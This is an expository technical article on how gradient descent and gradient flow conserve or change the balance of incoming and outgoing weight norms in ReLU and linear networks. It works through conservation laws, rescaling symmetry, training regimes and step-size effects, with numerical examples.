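# How gradient descent balances the weight norms of neurons, and what this means for generalisation

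## Overparameterised networks and what "balanced" means

A neural network computes an output from an input using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. Most networks in use are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights or neurons than they need to match the examples. Many different settings of the weights then fit every training example exactly, and these interpolating solutions can give different outputs for inputs outside the training set. Gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to reach some of these solutions rather than others, although the training objective does not distinguish between them. This tendency is called its implicit bias. Part of the bias concerns the sizes of weights. Under certain conditions, training keeps the weights on the two sides of a neuron, or in neighbouring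 layers, at comparable sizes, and neurons that learn the same thing end up about equally large. Researchers call all of these outcomes "balanced", although they are different properties and one can hold without another.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained the same networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. An overparameterised network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and 1,209,866 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images with true labels, and 50.51% on test images. With random labels it still reached 99.34% on the training images, but its test accuracy was 10.61%, which is about chance. A network that can memorise random labels this well could also fit the true labels in ways that generalise very badly,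 so a limit on what it can represent cannot explain why it avoids those solutions.

Adding neurons often does not make a network generalise worse, though one would expect it to. In *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017) found that 32 hidden neurons were enough to fit their MNIST training set of handwritten digits without error, but test error kept falling as they widened the network. They suggested that most of the perfect fits available to a large network would overfit badly, but that optimisation leads to one of low complexity, perhaps one with a small norm.

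A linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and one training example, the input (1, 1) with label 2, is enough to show such a preference. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit the example, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98). On the new input (1, −1), these three solutions give 0, 2 and 198. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), because the two input values are equal and so both weights change by the same amount at every step. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews the more general result that gradient descent on a linear regression converges to the fitting solution nearest its starting point. There is no comparably general result for regression with the nonlinear networks described below.

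Classical learning theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a whole class of models with good generalisation. Newer accounts appeal instead to a property of one model, such as its norm. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that these accounts call a low-norm model simple but lack a theorem connecting that simplicity with generalisation. Vardi is more hopeful about linear models, where he thinks standard norm-based bounds do explain generalisation, but he considers it unclear whether the known bounds for nonlinear networks are tight enough to describe practice. Similarly, even a proof that training favours balanced weights would not show that balanced weights predict better.

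### The network and its training

Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x), for j = 1, …, m.

Neuron j has a vector of incoming weights wⱼ and one outgoing weight aⱼ. It computes wⱼ · x for an input x, passes the result through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and adds aⱼ times that value to the network's output. The direction of wⱼ determines which inputs activate the neuron. The length ‖wⱼ‖ and the outgoing weight aⱼ together scale its contribution to the output.

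For n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a common loss is the mean squared error, here with a factor of one half:

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where θ stands for all the weights together. Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), with a step size η. As η shrinks towards zero, the sequence of steps approaches a smooth curve that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This limit is gradient flow. Theorists prefer it because some quantities that finite steps preserve only roughly stay exactly constant along the curve. Real training takes finite steps, usually with gradients from small random batches of examples, so a theorem about gradient flow is an idealisation of it.

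### One function, many weights

ReLU is positively homogeneous: ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called the rescaling symmetry. For example, a neuron with w = (3, 4) and a = 0.2 computes the same function as one with w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 1. On the input (1, 1), the first gives 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 and the second gives 1 × 1.4 = 1.4. Both give zero on any input that makes 3x₁ + 4x₂ negative. Since c can be any positive number, every interpolating solution belongs to an infinite family with identical outputs. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes the same symmetry for each neuron in ReLU networks with many layers and bias terms.

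Gradient descent does not preserve the symmetry. Suppose that the label for the input (1, 1) is 2.4, so that both versions of the neuron output 1 too little, and that each takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on this example. The version with w = (0.6, 0.8) moves to w = (0.7, 0.9) and a = 1.14, and its output rises from 1.4 to 1.82. The other version moves to w = (3.02, 4.02) and a = 0.9, and its output rises to 6.34, far above the target. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the size of the weight on the other side of the neuron, so the second version's small outgoing weight gets a large update because its incoming weights are large.

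Neyshabur and colleagues saw the same effect in a large network with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each. They initialised it randomly, then rescaled its neurons by random factors. Training on MNIST went much worse from the rescaled weights than from the original ones, although the network computed the same function with both.

### Small and large starting weights

The overall size of the starting weights also matters. A neuron with ‖w‖ = 100 and a = 100 has a response of 10,000 to a unit-length input along w (a mirror-image neuron with the opposite sign can cancel this at the start). To add 1 to that response, ‖w‖ and a each need to grow by only about 0.005. Changes this small hardly affect the direction of w, and the network's output is almost a linear function of its weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this behaviour lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*.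 If a neuron starts with ‖w‖ = a = 0.01, both have to grow a hundredfold before its response to the same input reaches 1. Neurons that start this small have time to turn before they grow, and the directions they turn to depend on the data. This is called the feature-learning or rich regime.

Chizat and colleagues compared the regimes by training networks of 50 neurons to imitate a fixed network of three, using 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. Test loss rose with the size of the starting weights and levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. In a two-dimensional version, the trained neurons aligned with the three target neurons when the starting weights were small, but barely moved when they were large, even though the network still fitted the examples. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, show the same contrast with 200 neurons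 and three targets by changing only a constant that multiplies the output.

Evidence from image classifiers supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. A widened version of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached 89.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ordinary training and 61.7% when Chizat and colleagues forced it into the lazy regime. But the lazy network reached only 61.0% on its own training images. Much of the gap is therefore a failure to fit the training data, which makes it weak evidence of how two interpolating solutions compare.

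Even when the overall scale of the weights is small, an unbalanced start can help or hinder feature learning in a ReLU network, depending on whether the incoming or outgoing weights are larger. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, varied the ratio between the two while keeping the overall scale small. The trained neurons lined up closely with the target directions when the outgoing weights started larger, but did not line up at all when the incoming weights started larger.

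### Teachers and students

Experiments like these use a teacher-student design. A fixed network, the teacher, generates the labels, and a second network, the student, is trained to match it. Their neurons are called teacher neurons and student neurons. Because the teacher is known, researchers can check which target direction each student neuron has learned and how large the neuron has become.

A version with Gaussian inputs is especially convenient for proofs. Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, use k teacher neurons v₁, …, vₖ and m student neurons w₁, …, wₘ, fix every outgoing weight at 1, and minimise

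L(W) = ½ E[(Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x) − Σₗ ReLU(vₗ · x))²],

where E is the average over inputs x whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. For such inputs the average has a closed form, which depends only on the lengths of the neurons and the angles between them. Here the student is overparameterised when m is larger than k.

With more students than teachers, there is another way to change the weights without changing the function. For a teacher v = (0, 2), two students at (0, 1) and (0, 1) match it perfectly, and so do two students at (0, 1.9) and (0, 0.1). The even and uneven splits have the same loss. They also have the same test error, because this loss already averages over every possible input, so students with zero loss have learned the teacher's function itself. The Gaussian setting can show which weights gradient descent picks, but testing whether that choice improves predictions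 requires going back to a finite set of examples.

### Three kinds of balance

The imbalance of a neuron is ‖w‖² − a², the squared norm of its incoming weights minus the squared norm of its outgoing ones. Three properties need separate names.

- Within-neuron balance means that a neuron's imbalance is zero or small. The neuron with w = (3, 4) and a = 0.2 has an imbalance of 25 − 0.04 = 24.96. Its rescaled twin, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 1, has an imbalance of zero.
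- Layer balance means that consecutive weight matrices have equal or similar Frobenius norms, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- Between-neuron balance means that neurons pointing in the same direction have norms within a constant factor of each other.

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) treats the first two together, because the imbalances of a hidden layer's neurons add up to the difference between the squared Frobenius norms on its two sides. If every neuron has zero imbalance, the layers must balance too, but the converse is false. For example, a hidden layer could have two neurons, one with w = (3, 4) and a = 1 and the other with w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 5. Their imbalances are +24 and −24, so neither neuron is balanced, yet both layers have a squared norm of 26.

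Between-neuron balance is only meaningful if the allowed factor between norms is fixed beforehand, because any two nonzero norms are within some factor of each other. The balance can also be loose. The bounds that Zhu and colleagues prove for trained students allow two students of the same teacher to differ in norm by a factor of up to 16.

Two small networks show that balance inside neurons and balance among them are independent. All four neurons point in the direction (0.6, 0.8).

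| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | w = (1.2, 1.6), a = 2 | w = (3, 4), a = 0.401 |
| The other neuron | w = (0.06, 0.08), a = 0.1 | w = (3, 4), a = 0.401 |
| Norms of the incoming weights | 2 and 0.1 | 5 and 5 |
| Imbalances | 0 and 0 | 24.84 and 24.84 |
| Output | 4.01 · ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) | 4.01 · ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) |

Network A has perfect within-neuron balance, but one of its neurons is twenty times as large as the other. Network B has two neurons of equal size, each with a large within-neuron imbalance. The two networks have the same output on every input, so they have the same test error on any data. If balance affects generalisation, it must do so through training, because gradient descent reaches different functions from balanced and unbalanced weights.

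### Other uses of the word

Several papers apply "balanced" to the starting point of training. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that every neuron starts with |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, which is exact within-neuron balance. Neyshabur and colleagues use it to mean that the incoming weight vectors of different neurons have roughly the same norm, whatever their directions. Independent Gaussian starting weights with standard deviation σ nearly guarantee this second kind of balance when the number of inputs d is large. In the setting of Zhu and colleagues, every norm starts between σ√d/2 and 2σ√d with high probability.

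Zhu and colleagues also have a "balance condition", which limits how many students each teacher has, regardless of the students' norms. They assign each student to the teacher with which it makes the smallest angle at initialisation, and require every teacher to have between m/3k and 3m/k students. With m = 30 students and k = 3 teachers, each teacher needs at least four. Students whose norms differ widely can still meet this condition, and equal norms don't guarantee it, because a teacher may have no students.

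In work on linear networks, which have no ReLU between their layers, "balanced" usually refers to a matrix equation. *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent* (Min, MacDonald and Vidal, 2024) defines an imbalance matrix Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ − WₗWₗᵀ for each pair of consecutive weight matrices, and the network is balanced when all of these matrices are zero. This condition is stronger than within-neuron balance. The diagonal entries compare the outgoing and incoming norms of each neuron, but the off-diagonal entries, which compare inner products between the weights of different neurons, must also be zero.

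Du and colleagues proved that gradient flow never changes a neuron's imbalance, so it preserves any within-neuron balance present at the start. Training seems instead to create the comparable norms that Zhu and colleagues found among students of the same teacher, at least under their assumptions about initialisation. Which kinds of balance survive finite steps and noisy gradients? When does training destroy existing balance, by making neurons unequal or sending them in different directions? And does any of this change the error on new data?

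## Incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron: the conserved difference

Suppose that gradient flow trains both layers of the network f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x). Du and colleagues proved that every hidden neuron then satisfies

d/dt (‖wⱼ‖² − aⱼ²) = 0.

Under gradient flow, the squared norms of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights always change by the same amount, so the difference between them, the neuron's imbalance, stays constant throughout training. This is true for any training set and any differentiable loss. A function of the weights that gradient flow never changes is a conserved quantity, and the statement that it stays constant is a conservation law.

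### Why the two norms change together

For the squared loss, write rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error on example i. The gradients for neuron j are

∂L/∂aⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ ReLU(wⱼ · xᵢ)

∂L/∂wⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ aⱼ ReLU′(wⱼ · xᵢ) xᵢ,

where ReLU′(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. Under gradient flow each weight moves at minus its gradient, so the chain rule gives

d(aⱼ²)/dt = 2aⱼ · daⱼ/dt = −(2/n) Σᵢ rᵢ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · xᵢ)

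d‖wⱼ‖²/dt = 2wⱼ · dwⱼ/dt = −(2/n) Σᵢ rᵢ aⱼ ReLU′(wⱼ · xᵢ)(wⱼ · xᵢ).

The right-hand sides are equal because ReLU(z) = ReLU′(z)z. Both sides of this identity are z when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. ReLU has no derivative at z = 0, but both sides are 0 there whatever value we choose for ReLU′(0).

The product aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · xᵢ) is the neuron's contribution to the output on example i. Both squared norms therefore grow when the neuron's contributions mostly have the opposite sign to the errors, and shrink when they mostly have the same sign. For another loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces rᵢ. The identity φ(z) = φ′(z)z also holds for a linear activation and for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. It fails for a sigmoid. A bias acts as an extra incoming weight on an input that always equals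 1, so its square is added to ‖wⱼ‖².

The proof requires both layers to be trained. Zhu and colleagues fix every outgoing weight at 1, so ‖w‖² changes while a² does not, and the imbalance is not conserved.

The constant difference between a² and ‖w‖² limits the values a neuron's weights can take. If a² starts larger than ‖w‖², then a² can never fall below the initial difference, so the outgoing weight never reaches zero and keeps its sign. If ‖w‖² starts larger, the incoming weights can never all be zero, but the outgoing weight can pass through zero, which switches the neuron between adding to the output and subtracting from it.

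### Deeper networks and whole layers

A hidden neuron in a deep network usually has several outgoing weights, which form a vector v. Let z be the neuron's total input, and let s be the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs of the next layer. The gradient for v is ReLU(z)s. The gradient for the incoming weights w is (v · s)ReLU′(z) times the vector of signals from the layer below. Both gradients have the same inner product with their own weights, ReLU(z)(v · s), so ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² stays constant. This holds at any depth because the later layers affect the neuron only through s.

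Summing these differences over the neurons in a hidden layer shows that gradient flow also keeps ‖W_h‖² − ‖W_(h+1)‖² constant, where W_h and W_(h+1) are the layer's incoming and outgoing weight matrices and the norms are Frobenius norms.

Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of an image. If each shared weight is counted once, as Du and colleagues do, the law for layers holds for any pattern of shared or missing connections. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, found a finer law for blocks with one hidden convolutional layer. For each hidden channel, the total squared norm of its incoming filters minus that of its outgoing filters stays constant.

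### Are the layers "automatically balanced"?

Du and colleagues prove that gradient flow preserves the imbalance a neuron starts with. The final weights are therefore nearly balanced only if the initial imbalance is small compared with their final size. This result is weaker than the paper's subtitle, "Layers are Automatically Balanced", suggests.

Consider two neurons that both grow until a‖w‖ reaches 1. One starts with an imbalance of 0.0001 and the other with an imbalance of 3. If δ is the imbalance and p the product a‖w‖, then

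‖w‖² = (√(δ² + 4p²) + δ)/2 and a² = (√(δ² + 4p²) − δ)/2.

| | Imbalance 0.0001 | Imbalance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖ and a at the start | 0.0125 and 0.0075 | 1.75 and 0.25 |
| Ratio ‖w‖/a at the start | 1.67 | 7 |
| ‖w‖ and a when a‖w‖ = 1 | 1.000025 and 0.999975 | 1.817 and 0.550 |
| Ratio ‖w‖/a when a‖w‖ = 1 | 1.00005 | 3.30 |
| Increase in each squared norm | 0.9999 | 0.2403 |

The ratio moves towards 1 in both columns, because adding the same amount to two unequal numbers shrinks their relative difference. Only the neuron with the small start ends up nearly balanced. If the other neuron kept growing until a‖w‖ = 100, its ratio would fall to 1.015, though its imbalance would still be 3. A neuron that starts small and never grows keeps its initial ratio.

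Du and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs. They ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent on 1,000 examples. In one run, the three weight matrices started with squared norms of about 0.1 each and ended at 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. In another, the squared norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1 and ended at 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The difference between the first two changed only from about 9 to 9.85, as finite steps do not keep it exactly constant. Their ratio fell from about 10 to 1.22 because both had grown so much.

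They also argue that common random initialisations make the initial differences small, but whether they do depends on the widths of the layers. Suppose each initial weight has variance 1/k, where k is the number of inputs to its layer. A neuron between two wide hidden layers of equal width then has incoming and outgoing squared norms of about 1 each. But if the last hidden layer has m neurons and feeds a single output, each of its neurons has an incoming squared norm of about 1 and an outgoing one of about 1/m. When m is large, the imbalance is close to 1 and stays there under gradient flow.

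### A stronger law for linear layers

If two consecutive layers have no activation function between them, gradient flow keeps a whole matrix constant:

d/dt (W_h W_hᵀ − W_(h+1)ᵀ W_(h+1)) = 0.

To see why, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W_(h+1)W_h. Then dW_h/dt = −W_(h+1)ᵀG and dW_(h+1)/dt = −GW_hᵀ. By the product rule, W_h W_hᵀ and W_(h+1)ᵀ W_(h+1) both change at the rate −W_(h+1)ᵀGW_hᵀ − W_hGᵀW_(h+1), so their difference is constant. Earlier proofs assumed that the whole network was linear, whereas Du and colleagues require only these two layers to be linear. In a fully linear network, every pair of consecutive layers has one such constant matrix, as *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) sets out.

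In a ReLU network, only the diagonal entries of this matrix, which are the imbalances of single neurons, are guaranteed to stay constant. An off-diagonal entry can change because its two neurons may be active on different examples.

The matrix law helps to prove that training converges. Such proofs are difficult partly because one layer's weights could grow without limit while the next layer's shrink, keeping the function they compute bounded. Du and colleagues factorise a matrix M as UVᵀ by minimising ½‖UVᵀ − M‖². If UᵀU − VᵀV starts small, gradient flow keeps it small. The loss never rises, so UVᵀ never gets further from M than it started. Together, these two facts bound both U and V.

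Imbalance can also help convergence, as Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, showed. Their simplest case has two scalar weights, u and v, and the loss L = ½(y − uv)². Gradient flow gives du/dt = (y − uv)v and dv/dt = (y − uv)u, which keeps d = u² − v² constant. The loss falls at the relative rate

−(dL/dt)/L = 2(u² + v²) = 2√(d² + 4(uv)²).

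This rate is never below 2|d|, so any nonzero imbalance makes the loss fall exponentially. With d = 0 the rate can be close to zero, because the origin is a saddle point and small balanced weights start near it. If u and v start at the initial values of ‖w‖ and a from the table above, the initial rate is 0.000425 for the pair with imbalance 0.0001 and 6.25 for the pair with imbalance 3. Balanced weights still converge exponentially if uv starts closer to y than zero is, since uv then stays away from zero.

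For linear networks with many inputs and outputs, Min and colleagues prove a similar bound using the eigenvalues of the imbalance matrix, with the incoming weights restricted to the r directions that the training inputs span. For a network with m outputs, the effective level of imbalance is the sum of the matrix's r-th largest eigenvalue and the m-th largest eigenvalue of its negative, where any eigenvalue below zero counts as zero. If this level is positive, the loss approaches its minimum exponentially, at a rate of at least twice the level times the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX, where X is the matrix of training inputs.

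A wide network with random weights meets this condition even though each neuron is nearly balanced. With a hidden layer of width h and initial weights of variance 1/h, the imbalance of each neuron shrinks towards zero as h grows, but the effective level exceeds 1 with high probability. The difference comes from the off-diagonal entries, which are small but numerous. A linear network can therefore be almost perfectly balanced within each neuron and still be far from satisfying the matrix condition.

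### The law as a consequence of symmetry

The rescaling symmetry gives a shorter proof that a ReLU neuron's imbalance is constant. Multiplying w by c and dividing a by c leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative of the loss with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 this means

w · ∂L/∂w − a · ∂L/∂a = 0.

Under gradient flow, ∂L/∂w = −dw/dt and ∂L/∂a = −da/dt. Substituting these gives w · dw/dt = a · da/dt, so ‖w‖² and a² change at the same rate. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the law for layers in the same way, by rescaling whole weight matrices.

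This proof also shows why gradient flow cannot balance a neuron. Balancing a neuron without changing the function requires rescaling it, and a small rescaling moves the weights in the direction (w, −a). The loss is flat in that direction, so its gradient has no component along it.

In physics, Noether's theorem derives a conserved quantity from every continuous symmetry of a large class of systems. For gradient flow the connection is weaker. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that independent conservation laws always give independent symmetries of the loss, but that some symmetries give no law. The paper's example is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Multiplying one layer by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the loss unchanged, which gives four independent continuous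 symmetries. But there are only three independent conservation laws, because rotating the hidden layer is a symmetry that gives no law.

A symmetry produces a conservation law only if the direction in which it moves the weights is the gradient of some function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives an example where it is not. For certain weights, the output stays the same if the bias of a neuron in the first hidden layer rises by t and the bias of each neuron in the second falls by t times the weight connecting the two. A function with this direction as its gradient would have to depend on the connecting weights, because they determine its slope in the second-layer biases. But the symmetry does not change the connecting weights, so the function's slope in them would have to be zero. That would mean the function does not depend on them, so no such function exists.

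### Whether there are other laws

In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) ask whether the known conservation laws are the only ones. They require a law to hold for every training set and every starting point. They count laws as independent only if their gradients are linearly independent, so the square of an imbalance does not count as a new law.

Their method counts the directions in which training can move the weights. Each possible training example pushes the weights in some direction, and alternating between examples can move them in further directions. If these directions together span q of the D dimensions of weight space, and q is the same at all nearby weights, there are exactly D − q independent conservation laws. A two-layer ReLU network with d inputs, m hidden neurons, k outputs and no biases has (d + k)m weights, and the directions span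 (d + k − 1)m dimensions, so there are m laws, which are the m imbalances.

Every conserved quantity of such a network is therefore, at least locally, a function of the imbalances. Nguyen and Montúfar found and repaired a gap in the published proof of this last step. Neurons with zero imbalance can still differ in size, so these conservation laws cannot explain balance between neurons, which must depend on the data or the starting weights. The counting proof does not cover networks in which two neurons switch on along exactly the same boundary, and neurons that learn the same direction approach that case.

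Results for deeper ReLU networks are less complete. In 2023 Marcotte and colleagues found no further laws in numerical checks on small examples. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) then proved that the known laws are the only ones that hold however the loss depends on the products of weights along paths through the network. Actual training sets might allow fewer kinds of dependence, in which case there could be additional laws.

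Some special cases have extra conservation laws. In a 2025 paper, Marcotte and colleagues give an example with a single input and two residual blocks, which are groups of layers whose input is added back to their output. Two laws come from the blocks themselves, and a third appears when certain weights have the same sign.

The skip connection does not change the conservation laws inside a block, because the input it adds does not depend on the block's weights. In a plain ReLU network, the laws for neighbouring layers link all the layers from first to last. For residual networks, however, the 2025 paper proves under mild conditions that no conserved quantity depends only on the last matrix of one block and the first matrix of the next. Balance inside each block therefore does not imply that different blocks have similar norms.

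Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have attention layers, each with one or more heads that combine information from different positions in a text. A head's query and key matrices affect its output only through their product, as do its value and output matrices. Each pair therefore behaves like two consecutive linear layers and has its own matrix law. The 2025 paper proved that a single head has no other laws but left the case of several heads open. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) showed that several heads together have no laws beyond those of the separate heads.

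The conservation law for neurons does not hold for every activation function used in transformers. GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to ReLU that lack its rescaling symmetry, and Tran and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer using either activation have no conserved quantities except constants. SwiGLU, which many recent language models use, multiplies a SiLU signal by a second signal that is linear in the input. For each hidden unit, the squared norm of the outgoing weights minus that of the weights producing the linear signal stays constant. The weights inside the SiLU do not appear in any conservation law.

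### Balanced weights as the smallest weights

Rescaling a neuron changes ‖w‖ and |a| but not their product, which determines the size of its contribution. The total squared norm is smallest when the two are equal, because

(a² + ‖w‖²)/2 − |a|‖w‖ = (|a| − ‖w‖)²/2 ≥ 0.

For example, balancing the neuron with w = (3, 4) and a = 0.2 cuts its total squared norm from 25.04 to 2.

A network can have every neuron balanced and still have larger weights than its function requires. For example, two neurons with the same incoming weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and outgoing weights a = 1 and a = −1 are each balanced, but their outputs cancel. Setting all their weights to zero would leave the network's function unchanged and reduce their total squared norm from 4 to 0. In a linear network, this pair does not satisfy the matrix condition. The inner product of their incoming weights is 1 and that of their outgoing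 weights is −1, so the off-diagonal entries of the imbalance matrix are 2 instead of 0.

The weights of a linear network are balanced in the matrix sense exactly when they have the smallest norm among all weights that compute the same function. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) extended this equivalence to tree tensor networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. Tree tensor networks generalise deep linear networks by arranging the layers in a tree and letting each node multiply the signals from several branches. Gradient flow keeps the imbalance matrix on every internal edge of the tree constant, so if all these matrices start at zero, they stay at zero. A flow that starts at a minimum-norm point therefore stays at minimum-norm points, although the norm itself can change as the network learns a different function.

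Furman and colleagues give initialisation near the origin as an example of a minimum-norm start, but small random weights meet the condition only approximately. Gradient flow preserves their small imbalance, whereas weight decay would remove it exponentially fast. The result does not cover ReLU networks, for which the conservation law guarantees only that balanced neurons keep the smallest norm that rescaling can give them.

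The minimum-norm condition can remove bad local minima, which are points where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, even though a lower loss is possible elsewhere. Furman and colleagues prove that a tree tensor network trained with squared loss has none among its minimum-norm points if it can represent the target exactly. They also construct a bad local minimum at an unbalanced point with a squared norm of 14, although other weights with a squared norm of 8 compute the same function. Even at minimum norm, learning can be very slow. For the parity function, which outputs whether the number of ones among n input bits is odd, they find a minimum-norm saddle point that becomes flatter as n grows.

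## How finite steps, gradient noise and weight decay change the imbalance

Finite steps, noisy gradients and weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, can each change the imbalance that gradient flow keeps constant. Two scalar weights, u for the incoming side of a neuron and v for the outgoing side, are enough to show how, with the loss

L = (uv − 1)²/2.

Write g = uv − 1 for the error and D = u² − v² for the imbalance.

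### One step of gradient descent

The gradient is gv for u and gu for v. A step of size s therefore gives u′ = u − sgv and v′ = v − sgu, and

u′² − v′² = u² − v² − 2sguv + 2sguv + s²g²v² − s²g²u² = D(1 − s²g²).

The terms proportional to s cancel, as the conservation law implies. The terms in s² remain, so the step multiplies D by 1 − (sg)². This makes |D| smaller as long as |sg| is below √2.

If u = 2 and v = 0.1, the error is g = −0.8 and the imbalance is D = 3.99. A step of size 0.1 multiplies D by 0.9936, and a step of size 0.4 multiplies it by 0.8976. As the error shrinks, the fraction of D that each step removes shrinks with the square of the error. Repeated steps of size 0.1 end at D ≈ 3.95, and steps of size 0.4 end at D ≈ 3.33. Gradient descent that converges smoothly therefore removes only a little of the imbalance before the error vanishes.

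Ginsburg (2020), in *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, derived the same kind of formula for a chain of scalar layers w₁, …, w_d. If W is the product of all the layers and the loss is (W − 1)²/2, a gradient step of size s multiplies wᵢ² − wⱼ² by 1 − s²(W − 1)²p², where p is the product of the layers other than i and j. He proved that the imbalance never grows if W starts within ½ of its target and the step size adapts to the weights. He also pointed out that the imbalance may not reach zero, because the loss may reach zero first.

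For a ReLU neuron with a vector of incoming weights, a finite step can increase the imbalance. Let G be the average over the training examples of rᵢ ReLU′(w · xᵢ) xᵢ, where rᵢ is the error on example i. The gradient is aG for w and w · G for a, so one step changes the imbalance ‖w‖² − a² by

s²(a²‖G‖² − (w · G)²).

If w points along G, this multiplies the imbalance by 1 − s²‖G‖², as in the scalar case. If w is perpendicular to G, the imbalance rises by s²a²‖G‖². A balanced neuron whose w is still changing direction therefore ends up with a larger incoming than outgoing weight norm.

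For whole layers, the imbalance changes at each step by s² times the difference between the squared norms of the two layers' gradients. In the run where Du and colleagues saw the difference between the first two layers grow slightly, the first layer must have had the larger gradients overall.

Marcotte and colleagues bounded this drift for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch at each step. If the mean squared norm of the gradient never exceeds C, the expected change in an imbalance is at most C times the sum of the squared step sizes. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound. They tested this scaling on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a convolutional network with residual blocks, using 50 steps and step sizes between 0.001 and 0.005. The relative drift between two layers of the first block grew in proportion to the square of the step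 size, as did the drift between the query and key matrices of a small transformer. These runs were short and used small steps, conditions under which the conservation law should hold best.

### Large steps cannot settle at unbalanced minima

The step size also limits which minima gradient descent can stay at. At any point with uv = 1, the Hessian of the loss has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²). Its eigenvalues are 0, along the curve of minima, and u² + v², across it, so the sharpness of a minimum is u² + v². Near the minimum, each step multiplies a small displacement across the curve by 1 − s(u² + v²). The displacement grows if this factor is below −1. Apart from exceptional starting points, gradient descent can therefore settle only where

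u² + v² ≤ 2/s.

Since (u² + v²)² = D² + 4u²v², the sharpness at a minimum equals √(D² + 4). The condition becomes

|D| ≤ √(4/s² − 4).

For s = 0.4 the limit is about 4.6, and for s = 0.1 it is about 19.9. The run from u = 2 and v = 0.1 started below both limits, so neither step size forced it to become more balanced.

Training behaves very differently when the imbalance starts above the limit. With u = 3, v = 0.3 and s = 0.3, the initial imbalance D is 8.91 and the limit is 6.36. The error starts at −0.1, then changes sign and grows at each step: 0.17, −0.30, 0.52, −0.89, 1.42, −2.11. The loss rises more than four-hundredfold. Larger errors also shrink D faster, so it falls from 8.91 to 8.59 in the first four steps and to 2.46 in the next six, after which the weights converge at a sharpness of about 3.2. The large imbalance causes the instability, which then reduces the imbalance, in this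 case to far below the limit.

The sharpness condition does not guarantee that gradient descent converges at all. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved convergence for a version with two vectors x and y and the loss (μ − x · y)²/2, where μ is positive. From almost every starting point (x₀, y₀), gradient descent reaches a global minimum if

s ≤ min{4/(‖x₀‖² + ‖y₀‖² + 4μ), 1/(3μ)}.

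The minimum then satisfies ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² ≤ 2/s, and hence ‖x − y‖² ≤ 2/s − 2μ. When training starts near a very unbalanced minimum, the first bound on the step size is almost 4 divided by the sharpness there, about twice what standard theory allows. With μ = 1, the theorem never allows a step size above 1/3, so it covers no run with s = 0.4. For the start at (3, 0.3), it allows step sizes up to about 0.305, so it covers the run with s = 0.3.

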